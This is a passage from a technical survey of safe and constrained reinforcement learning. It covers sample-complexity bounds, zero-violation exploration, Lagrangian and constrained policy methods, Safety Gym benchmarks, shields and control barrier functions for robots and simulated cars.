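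These totals show how the requirement scales, but they don't predict how long a real run would take. With the constants from the proofs, the guaranteed numbers would be more than 10,000 times larger. $\zeta$ has to be greater than zero, but the designers don't have to know its value in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra queries are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. For $\zeta=1$, this adds only 1% to the strict total.

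### Other settings

The quantity $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the margin as a share of the largest possible cost. Enforcing the constraint strictly multiplies the number of samples needed by one over the square of this share, so a 10% margin requires 100 times as much data and a 1% margin requires 10,000 times as much. Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the theory to other settings, and the same factor appears in all of them.

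| Setting | Relaxed goal | Strict goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, discounted | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Real episodes of $H$ steps | $\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{H^2}{\zeta^2}$ |
| Long-run average | $\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA(B+W)}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{1}{\zeta^2}$ |
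| $D$ linear features | $\frac{D^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}$ |
| $m$ constraints | $\frac{mSA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{m^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{m^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}$ |

In the second row, the agent has no simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved that the sample requirement grows at the same rates as with a generative model, even when the agent learns only from episodes it runs from the starting state. The numbers in this row are episodes, so the number of environment steps is $H$ times larger. This is partly because their environment may behave differently at each step of an episode, which gives the agent $H$ times as many probabilities to learn.

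Neither discounting nor episodes suit a machine that runs without a natural end, such as a sensor network with a limit on average power. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) therefore measures reward and cost as averages over an unlimited run. Two other quantities replace the horizon. $B$ limits the expected time before the system settles into the states it keeps revisiting, and $W$ limits how much the starting state can matter in total, beyond its effect on the long-run average. The designers must supply both limits, and the proof also needs a technical condition on how much outcomes vary. The margin $\zeta$ is now an average per step and already lies between 0 and 1.

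A bound that depends on the number of states becomes useless when there are millions of them. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, replaced $SA$ with $D^2$, where $D$ is the number of features that describe each state and action. With 20 features, $D^2$ is 400 however many states there are, which equals $SA$ in the worked example. The bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which they suspect a better analysis could remove. The larger drawback is that somebody must have enough prior knowledge to supply features in which the rewards, the costs and all transition probabilities are linear.

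Real machines usually have several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints $m$ for the relaxed goal and to $m^3$ for the strict one. Five constraints would multiply the strict requirement by 125. The cubic growth may be due more to the proof than to the problem, since an earlier bound that the paper cites grows only in proportion to $m$, with one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ that extra factor is 10, which makes the combined factor 50 for five constraints.

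### What strict feasibility leaves out

"Strict" feasibility applies to an average over policies. The algorithm of Vaswani and his co-authors returns a mixture of all the policies it computed, and only the mixture as a whole has to meet the budget. In the setting of Wei and colleagues, running such a mixture means that the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. With a budget of 5, a mixture that draws a policy with a cost of 2 half the time and a policy with a cost of 8 the other half is strictly feasible, but a robot that drew the second policy would stay over the budget permanently.

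Strict feasibility also applies only to the policy the algorithm returns. It does not limit harm while the agent collects data. In the worked example with $\zeta=1$, the learner needs 100,000 samples of every action in every state, including actions that send the robot down the stairs. This does no damage in a simulator. The algorithm for real episodes samples less evenly, but it underestimates the cost of rarely tried actions so that it will try them. The policies it runs before it finishes can therefore exceed the budget.

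### Staying within the budget while learning

To keep every policy safe from the first episode on, an agent needs something safe to start with. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that knows one strictly safe policy and its expected cost $c^0$, which is below the budget $d$. The agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards and costs of individual actions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost:

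1. From the data so far, it estimates all the probabilities, rewards and costs, with error margins that shrink as the number of visits grows.
2. It adds the error margins to the costs and works out how expensive the known safe policy could be in the worst case. If the answer is at least halfway from $c^0$ to $d$, it runs the safe policy for another episode.
3. Otherwise it considers every policy whose worst-case cost is within $d$ and runs the one with the highest reward under optimistic estimates.

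With high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget in expectation. Regret against the best safe policy grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so the average regret per episode goes to zero.

The guaranteed limit on how many episodes the agent spends on the safe policy alone grows as $H^4S^3A/(d-c^0)^2$ for margins up to 1. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, that is $4\times10^{10}$ episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The number actually needed may be far lower. Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on learning from episodes attributes extra factors in earlier analyses with a known safe policy to loose steps in the proofs.

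If the agent knows that some policy achieves the cost $c^0$ but not which one, a second algorithm from the 2021 paper keeps the total violation below a constant, however long the agent runs. Earlier algorithms allowed a total that grew as $\sqrt{K}$. The constant is large, at least proportional to the same $H^4S^3A/(d-c^0)^2$. In this total, episodes below the budget also make up for episodes above it, so an agent with a budget of 5 that alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 10 has a total violation of zero.

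### What the safe policy is worth

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) extended zero-violation learning to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, that people may weigh differently. They count only violations, so episodes that stay below the safety limit cannot offset those that exceed it. Their agent can also explore once and then compute a safe policy for any weighting without more data. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes.

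The paper compares three levels of prior knowledge. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy and its costs can avoid violations from the first episode. An agent that knows the policy but not its costs can also avoid violations, by first running the policy until its average cost is clearly below the budget. With 10 steps per episode, a margin of 1, one constraint, a million planned episodes and 99% confidence, this takes at most about 16,000 episodes, all of them safe. An agent that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists has to search for one and may break the constraint during the search. For the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the search could take on the order of $4\times10^8$ episodes. After that, every policy the agent runs is safe.

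Zero violation means only that the expected cost stays within the budget. Suppose the wheeled robot has episodes of 200 steps, a budget of 5 steps of contact, and a known safe policy that averages 2. An unknown policy could spend all 200 steps in contact. If the agent runs the unknown policy with probability 3/198, or about 1.5%, and the safe policy otherwise, its expected cost is at most 5. The algorithm does this in its first episode, with uniformly random actions as the unknown policy. If the random policy is chosen, the robot may spend all 200 steps pressed against a cabinet in an episode that still counts as safe.

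### Safe exploration without a reward

In reward-free exploration, an agent collects data without seeing any reward and must then compute a near-optimal policy for whatever reward people later choose. This seems hard to combine with safety, because a good policy for a later task may pass through states that the agent was not allowed to visit while exploring.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, showed that an agent given a safe baseline policy needs nearly no additional samples to explore safely. The agent runs the baseline until it can predict the baseline's safety cost well. Then, among the policies whose worst-case cost is within the budget, it repeatedly picks the one whose outcome it is least certain about, and stops once even that uncertainty is small.

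Mixing also lets the data cover policies that the agent could never run in full. If the agent can safely run a forbidden policy in 2% of episodes and the baseline in the rest, this mixture visits every state at least 2% as often as the forbidden policy would. The agent's uncertainty about the forbidden policy is then at most about 50 times its uncertainty about the mixture, so exploring until uncertainty about the mixture is very small keeps uncertainty about the forbidden policy small too.

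Without a constraint, the method needs about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best earlier result. With safe exploration it needs

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

Here the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, $\zeta$ is the margin of the safest possible policy, and $\kappa$ is the margin of the baseline. When the agent needs high accuracy, the baseline hardly affects the number of samples. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.05$, its term adds 4%. The title's phrase "nearly no additional" holds only if one treats $\zeta$ as a constant. A $\zeta$ of 0.5 multiplies the data by 4, but a $\zeta$ of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. If the later task comes with a new constraint, the bound is also divided by the square of that constraint's margin. When both margins are 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 times the one without constraints.

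### Showing that a failure is rare

Since an average can hide rare catastrophes, the direct check is to run the finished policy many times and count the failures. Suppose $n$ independent trials all go well. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

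Sixty episodes without a crash are enough to rule out a crash rate of 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million crash-free episodes, or almost six years of continuous running at one minute per episode.

A policy has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million completes three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy with a rate of one in ten million. A single failure raises the upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so passing then takes 4.7 million trials in total.

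The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and the policy stays the same. A million runs in one room provide little evidence about other rooms. Changing the policy resets the count to zero, so an agent that keeps learning can never complete the test.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers know that the robot can fall down the stairs only if it first loses track of its position and its edge sensor then fails. They run 3,000 trials to test how often the robot gets lost, and another 3,000 to test how often the sensor fails once it is lost. If neither failure occurs, they can conclude with about 90% confidence that each probability is below one in a thousand, and so that the probability of a fall is below one in a million. Testing for falls directly would take about three million trials. The second set of trials has to start with the robot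 already lost at the top of the stairs, which is easy to arrange with a generative model, but on a real staircase each trial would risk the robot. The bound also does not hold if the robot can fall in a way the engineers did not think of.

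## Learning the constraint by trial and error

An agent that receives a cost signal can learn to avoid harm with very little other prior knowledge. It does not need a simulator, a safe policy or a description of the hazards, but it finds out which actions are harmful only by taking them.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common algorithm fines the agent for harm and keeps adjusting the fine. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the safety budget, the combined objective is

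$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the fine for one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and measures the average cost $J_c$.
2. It updates the fine by $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. It changes the policy in the direction that increases $J_r-\lambda J_c$.

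The penalty rises while the agent is over the budget and falls while the agent is under it. Vaswani and colleagues used a similar primal-dual method with a generative model.

Suppose the wheeled robot has a budget of 5 steps of contact per episode and can save time by squeezing past the furniture. A policy that averages $c$ steps of contact earns a reward of $3c-0.1c^2$. With no fine, the best policy averages 15 steps of contact. With a fine of $\lambda$, it averages $15-5\lambda$ steps, or none if $\lambda$ is 3 or more. The fine starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.3, and for simplicity we assume the robot switches to the best policy for the new fine after every update.

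| | Fine $\lambda$ | Contact per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Update 1 | $0+0.3\,(15-5)=3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Update 2 | $3+0.3\,(0-5)=1.5$ | 7.5 | 16.9 |
| Update 3 | $1.5+0.3\,(7.5-5)=2.25$ | 3.75 | 9.8 |

The violations come first because the fine stays at zero until harm is measured. The first update then raises the fine too far, so the robot avoids all contact and earns nothing. The fine then drops so far that the robot breaks the constraint again. The swings shrink, and the policy settles at 5 steps of contact with a fine of 2. A smaller step size of 0.1 removes the swings in this example, but contact then falls from 15 steps to 10, 7.5 and 6.25, so every policy along the way exceeds the budget.

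Oscillation is more persistent in real training because the policy takes time to adjust to changes in the penalty and the agent has only a noisy estimate of $J_c$. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) also attributes it to the falling penalty. Once the policy is safe, the penalty drops, reward dominates the objective again, and the next updates may push the policy back over the limit.

A high initial fine doesn't prevent the first violations either, because the fine multiplies the agent's cost estimate, and an agent that has never touched a cabinet has no such estimate. A common refinement, PID control, sets the fine from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the trend. Liu and colleagues tested both methods with Soft Actor-Critic. The finished policies' average cost exceeded the limit in four of eight tasks under the plain Lagrangian method and in three under PID control.

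### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of using a slowly adjusting fine. It searches only policies that behave much like the current one, predicts their reward and cost from the latest data, and, among those with predicted costs within the limit, picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If no nearby policy qualifies, it takes a step that only reduces cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for this problem that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraint at every iteration, but adds that its approximations sometimes lead to bad updates. In the eight tasks of Liu and colleagues, CPO's final policies had average costs between 1.7 and 61 against a limit of 25,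 and exceeded the limit in six tasks. Training lasted one or three million steps, and CPO was still improving in several tasks when it ended.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 so researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks. According to Packt Hub, it had 18 environments, plus nine for debugging task performance separately from safety. A simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds a racing car, an ant-like robot, camera images, tasks for several agents, and tasks that reward running fast but set a speed limit.

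The robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked danger zone, hits a pillar, touches or moves a fragile vase, or runs into one of the moving objects called gremlins. None of these hazards ends the episode. A robot that enters a danger zone can drive out and continue to its goal, and the agent can learn from the whole sequence. In some of the speed tasks, a fall does end the episode, but the cost in those tasks is based on speed, not falls.

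An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, with a typical budget of 25. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained on-policy methods for 5 million steps per task. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) trained them for 10 million steps in Safety Gym, which took 85 minutes of computing with a standard Lagrangian method. On a physical machine, 10 million steps would take days or weeks at the control rates of the race car and the four-legged robot described earlier.

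| Steps | Race car (60 per second) | Four-legged robot (one per 0.12 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 hours | 33 hours |
| 5 million | 23 hours | 167 hours |
| 10 million | 46 hours | 333 hours |

These times leave out resets, repairs and charging. An agent that used exactly its budget of 25 in every episode would count as perfectly compliant, even though it would be in violation for 250,000 of its 10 million steps.

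Step counts from different papers are not always comparable, because some groups speed up the navigation tasks by making each simulated step 2.5 times as long. An episode then has 400 steps instead of 1,000, and a budget of 10 allows the same share of unsafe steps as the usual 25.

The clearest figures on accumulated harm come from simulated driving. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained a car to overtake on a highway and to get through an intersection and a T-junction that had no traffic lights. The car chose an action every quarter of a second, so the 512,000 training steps amount to about 36 hours of driving. Under an on-policy Lagrangian method with PID control, the car collided or left the road between 3,697 and 5,513 times during training, depending on the scenario. At the T-junction this happened once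 every 23 seconds on average, and the trained car still collided in 195 of 2,000 test runs.

In this experiment, a crash ended the episode. Without this rule, a car that left the road early in training might stay there until time ran out, filling the stored data with useless steps. When Li and his co-authors assigned a lower cost to leaving the road than to a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles. They eventually set both costs to 10.

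### Why reused data make harm look smaller

An off-policy method learns from its stored steps with the help of a critic, a learned function that estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each stored step, the critic $\hat Q_c$ moves its estimate towards

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there. One real collision can therefore improve the estimates for many earlier situations, even if a much older policy caused it.

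The policy is trained to choose actions with low estimated cost, but some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 6.9 on average. The policy picks that action, and its underestimate becomes part of the target for earlier states, so the error spreads. Off-policy learning makes this worse because the stored data come from older policies and may contain little information about what the current one does.

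Errors in estimated reward do less damage than errors in estimated cost. If the critic overestimates every reward by 3, the best action still looks best. But the penalty depends on whether the estimated cost is above or below the budget. With a budget of 8, a true cost of 10 should raise the penalty, but an estimate of 6.9 lowers it. Wu and colleagues found that the plain Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic severely underestimated cost and often broke the constraint.

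### Conservative cost estimates

Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), has two parts. The first is a pessimistic cost estimate. CAL trains four or six cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and uses their mean plus $k$ standard deviations, usually with $k=0.5$. If four critics estimate an action's cost at 6, 7, 8 and 11, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so CAL uses 8.9. This exceeds a budget of 8.5, while the mean alone would make the action look safe.

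Pessimism alone would keep the agent well inside the budget and lose reward. The second part, local policy convexification, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the budget. In effect it replaces the fine $\lambda$ with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(\hat Q_c^{\text{high}}-d)\big\}$$

where $\hat Q_c^{\text{high}}$ is the pessimistic estimate and $\rho$ is a constant. With $\lambda=2$ and $\rho=10$, the fine becomes 3 as soon as the estimate is 0.1 over the budget, and 1 when it is 0.1 under. The policy gets pulled back before $\lambda$ itself has had time to change, which damps the swings. The agent then collects most of its data around one policy, the critics come to agree about it, and the pessimistic margin shrinks. The agent can gradually use more of its real budget.

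In both Safety Gym and the speed tasks, CAL matched the reward of the best on-policy methods. It took far fewer steps than the 5 million they used and had fewer violations during training. None of the on-policy methods stayed within the limit in every task. With $k=0$, CAL never learned a safe policy in two of the navigation tasks, and without the squared penalty, its performance oscillated severely.

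Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a live advertising platform, where it set bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. Each advertiser had a target return on its spending, and the algorithm could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. It still missed the return target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other four methods.

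CAL's savings depend partly on how much information the cost signal carries. In the speed tasks, its cost was originally the robot's actual speed. Li and colleagues instead used a cost of 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it. They found that frequent updates with such sparse signals quickly made the policy too cautious, so they ran CAL with one update per environment step instead of the usual 20. The speed limit is also prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues set it at half the speed of an agent that had trained for a million steps without a constraint.

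### Exploring within the budget

A pessimistic cost estimate does not control where the agent explores. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ORAC, which shifts each exploratory action towards actions with higher reward or lower cost under optimistic estimates. ORAC finds good policies but does not limit the cost incurred during exploration.

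Li and colleagues added such a limit in their algorithm, COX-Q. If the predicted cost is within the budget, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward. If it is over, COX-Q removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward. It then shortens the shift so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. For example, if the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 6 and each unit of shift adds 8, the action can move by at most half a unit. When recent costs have been too high, COX-Q normally also reduces the largest shift it allows. To counter underestimation of the cost, it can discard its cost critics' lowest predictions and average the rest.

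In the driving experiment, the method that was safest during training did not produce the safest final policy. The table gives the figures for overtaking, the intersection and the T-junction, in that order.

| Method | Unsafe events during training | Collisions in 2,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy Lagrangian | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 | 331 / 183 / 195 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian | 1,570 / 1,755 / 1,965 | 194 / 33 / 55 |
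| CAL | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 | 186 / 23 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 | 97 / 18 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 | 99 / 12 / 21 |

CAL did less harm than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, but COX-Q's finished policy collided less often in all three. COX-Q would therefore be the better choice for training in a simulator, and CAL for training on a real road. Each method had only one training run per scenario, though, so the smaller differences could be chance. ORAC's low number of collisions when overtaking is misleading, because in 887 of the 2,000 runs its car didn't reach the goal in time.

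None of these policies met the budget, which was an expected cost of 0.01 per episode. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10, so the budget allows one event per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q's finished policies had between 7 and 52 collisions and departures from the road per 1,000 episodes.

The new exploration rule helped most where reward and safety conflicted. It kept the safety cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget in the speed tasks, but made little difference in the navigation tasks, where obstacles were sparse. There, the critics underestimated cost early on, and the agent broke the constraint before it had enough data to predict where harm would occur. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation of cost, not exploration, was the main bottleneck in tasks where costs are rare.

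### Learning more from rare failures

Mani and colleagues' method, SHAPO, makes an on-policy agent pessimistic about how well its own policy works. Before each update, it computes a slightly altered policy that should do worse than the current one. It then works out the direction of improvement from that worse policy and applies it to the current one.

In a simplified case with normally distributed actions, SHAPO's correction is about 30% larger than usual when an action three standard deviations from the average turns out badly, and about 24% smaller when it turns out well. For an action one standard deviation from the average, the difference is only about 1%. These figures assume a fairly large alteration. With the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the 30% increase would be about 4%.

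Mani and colleagues judged SHAPO by harm during training, which many papers leave out. Adding SHAPO to several existing on-policy methods reduced harm, improved reward or did both in two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks. It also made episodes with very high harm rarer. Applying the same idea only to the critic didn't help and could increase harm. However, SHAPO does not save many steps, since each Safety Gym run still took 10 million.

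### Stopping the swings

SGPC, the method of Liu and colleagues, deals with the oscillation around the limit. When the cost critic predicts that the policy's action in a stored state exceeds the limit, SGPC samples a few similar actions and looks for one with a lower predicted violation. It then pulls the policy towards that action. A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. The multiplier rises whenever SGPC finds a better action and never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy drifts back over the limit. SGPC affects only training updates and never replaces an action that the agent is about to take.

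SGPC combined with Soft Actor-Critic had average final costs between 0 and 14.4 in the eight tasks, all below the limit of 25. The plain Lagrangian version's average costs ranged from 0.5 to 195. These are averages over 500 test episodes per task, and single episodes varied widely. In the button task, the average cost was 14.4 with a standard deviation of 19.6, so some episodes must have had costs over 25. All these costs were measured after training, so they do not include harm during training.

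The next table compares the main methods, all of which receive only a cost signal and a budget. All the runs were in simulators that reset themselves. Someone would have to reset a physical robot, so the last column gives a rough minimum for human labour.

| Method | Environment steps | Harm measured | Resets (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy Lagrangian | 512,000 (driving) | 3,697–5,513 unsafe events during training | 3,700–5,500 |
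| CPO | 1–3 million | Average final cost 1.7–61, limit 25 | 1,000–3,000 |
| CAL | 512,000 (driving) | 739–1,675 unsafe events during training | 2,100 |
| COX-Q | 512,000 (driving) | 1,123–1,794 unsafe events during training | 2,100 |
| SHAPO | 10 million (Safety Gym) | Cost per training step, usually lower than without SHAPO | 10,000 |
| SGPC | 1–3 million | Average final cost 0–15.6, limit 25 | 1,000–3,000 |

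The step counts leave out the trial runs that the designers needed to find good settings, as does the four-legged robot's hour of learning to walk. CAL's $\rho$ ranges from 10 to 1,000 depending on the robot, and Mani and colleagues searched a grid of values for SHAPO's two settings. On hardware, every extra run would add violations.

### A limit on every state

A budget always leaves room for some harm. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a safety margin $g(s)$ that must never become negative. This is the limit at every step described earlier, with the sign reversed. Their algorithm, JointSAC, learns a safety value, which is roughly the smallest margin the robot will have from now on, and uses it to cap the value of the task. Leaving out the disturbances and a term that vanishes as the discount factor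 approaches 1, the rule is

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\ \ Q^{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}$$

Suppose a shortcut has an expected reward of 10 and a safety value of −2, while a detour has an expected reward of 7 and a safety value of 8. The shortcut's overall value is then −2 and the detour's is 7, so the robot takes the detour without first having to wait for a penalty to settle.

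The cap must not interfere with the choice between safe actions, so the designers multiply the margin by a large constant. The sufficient size in the proof is

$$K^{*}=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest margin that the safe policies keep. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this comes to 1,010. Constants that large can make training unstable, so in practice the designers raise $K$ as far as they can by trial and error.

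Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks while an adversary disturbed the robot. After training, JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. The highest average cost on any task was 17 for an off-policy Lagrangian method and 153 for an on-policy one. A safety filter had costs of at most 0.35 but earned less reward than JointSAC on ten of the 11 tasks.

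These results are for finished policies. The proof that a safe policy stays safe as learning continues applies only to finite problems, not to the neural networks in the experiments, and only once the learned values already describe a safe policy. JointSAC also needs more prior knowledge than the methods with a budget. It learns from a margin that shrinks as the robot approaches a hazard, so it can learn from a near miss, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 reveals a hazard only when the robot hits it. Somebody has to define this margin for every hazard, and the robot must be able to measure it. Rao and colleagues note that this is often difficult in unstructured environments.

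### Practising in a learned model

A world model is a dynamics model that usually compresses the agent's observations, such as camera images, and predicts how the compressed state, the reward and the cost will change. The agent trains the model on its real steps, then practises on imagined sequences that start from stored situations. If it has 100,000 real steps and imagines 15 more from each, it gets 1.5 million imagined steps.

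LAMBDA (As et al., 2022) applied this idea to CMDPs. It keeps several plausible models and uses the best case to estimate a policy's reward and the worst case to estimate its cost. SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) combined a world model with the Lagrangian method. Its tests included simulated driving with a cost limit close to zero.

A world model lets an agent learn more from each failure, but the model still has to learn about hazards from real experience. If its training data contains no collisions, it has no basis for predicting one. Small errors also accumulate over an imagined sequence. If each predicted step is accurate enough 98% of the time, a 15-step sequence has about a 74% chance of being accurate throughout, and a 100-step sequence only 13%. Short sequences limit this problem but can miss harm that comes later. Newer model-based methods, such as that of Vignola and colleagues,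 use the model's uncertainty to keep the agent safe during exploration, and they start from more prior knowledge.

It is unclear whether the best model-free methods have caught up with world models in sample efficiency. Li and colleagues left SafeDreamer out of their comparison because they considered model-based methods fundamentally different, and the main comparisons for SHAPO, SGPC and JointSAC also included no world model. Li and colleagues suggest combining COX-Q with a world model, because their limit on exploration costs is unreliable early in training, when the critics have been trained on too few examples of harm to predict it.

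## Supplying a model of the hazards in advance

An agent does not need examples of harm if engineers already know which actions cause it and can write that knowledge down. A component placed between the agent and the machine can then check each proposed action and replace the unsafe ones. Computer scientists tend to call this component a shield, while control engineers call it a safety filter. It works before the agent has learned anything, but its protection depends on how well the engineers have described the hazards.

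### From a safety rule to a table of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a program can build a shield in four steps from a rule and a rough model. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent decides whether the inlet valve should be open or closed, and it tries to use as little energy as possible.

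1. The engineer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In symbols, "never overflow" is $\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always".
2. The engineer supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real system might do. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.
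3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states, in which the environment plays against the agent. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the unmarked states, the agent can obey the rule forever.
4. For each unmarked state, the program lists the actions that lead to another unmarked state whatever the environment does.

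The result is a table of allowed actions. In whole litres, the tank's table comes to this:

| Valve | Level | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 | Open |
| | 2–93 | Either |
| | 94–99 | Keep closed |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 1–3 | Keep open |
| | 4–97 | Either |
| | 98–99 | Close |
| Changed less than 3 seconds ago | Any | Keep the current setting |

The 93-litre limit shows why the shield has to plan ahead. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if no water flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could raise the level to 100.

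A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If it replaces the choice, the designers can either penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then break the safety rule. The safety guarantee ends as soon as the real environment does something the model excludes. In the game used to compute the shield, that event is a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on.

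### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a table can cover them only by dividing them into cells. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method that uses a formula instead. It applies to machines whose motion has the form $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,a$, where $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f$ is the motion without any action, and $G$ describes the effect of the action $a$. The engineer chooses a control barrier function $b(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

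$$\nabla b(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,b(s)$$

The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes. Far from the edge, $b$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there. The constant $\kappa$ sets how early the filter begins to slow the machine down. At every step, the filter looks for the allowed action closest to the agent's choice:

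$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a-a_{\text{agent}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality above}$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

Suppose the wheeled robot drives straight at a wall and must stay ten centimetres away from it. Its action is its speed, and $b$ is its distance to the wall minus 0.1 metres. With $\kappa=1$ per second, the inequality limits the speed in metres per second to $b$. The filter therefore cuts a requested speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s at 40 centimetres from the wall, and to 0.1 m/s at 20 centimetres.

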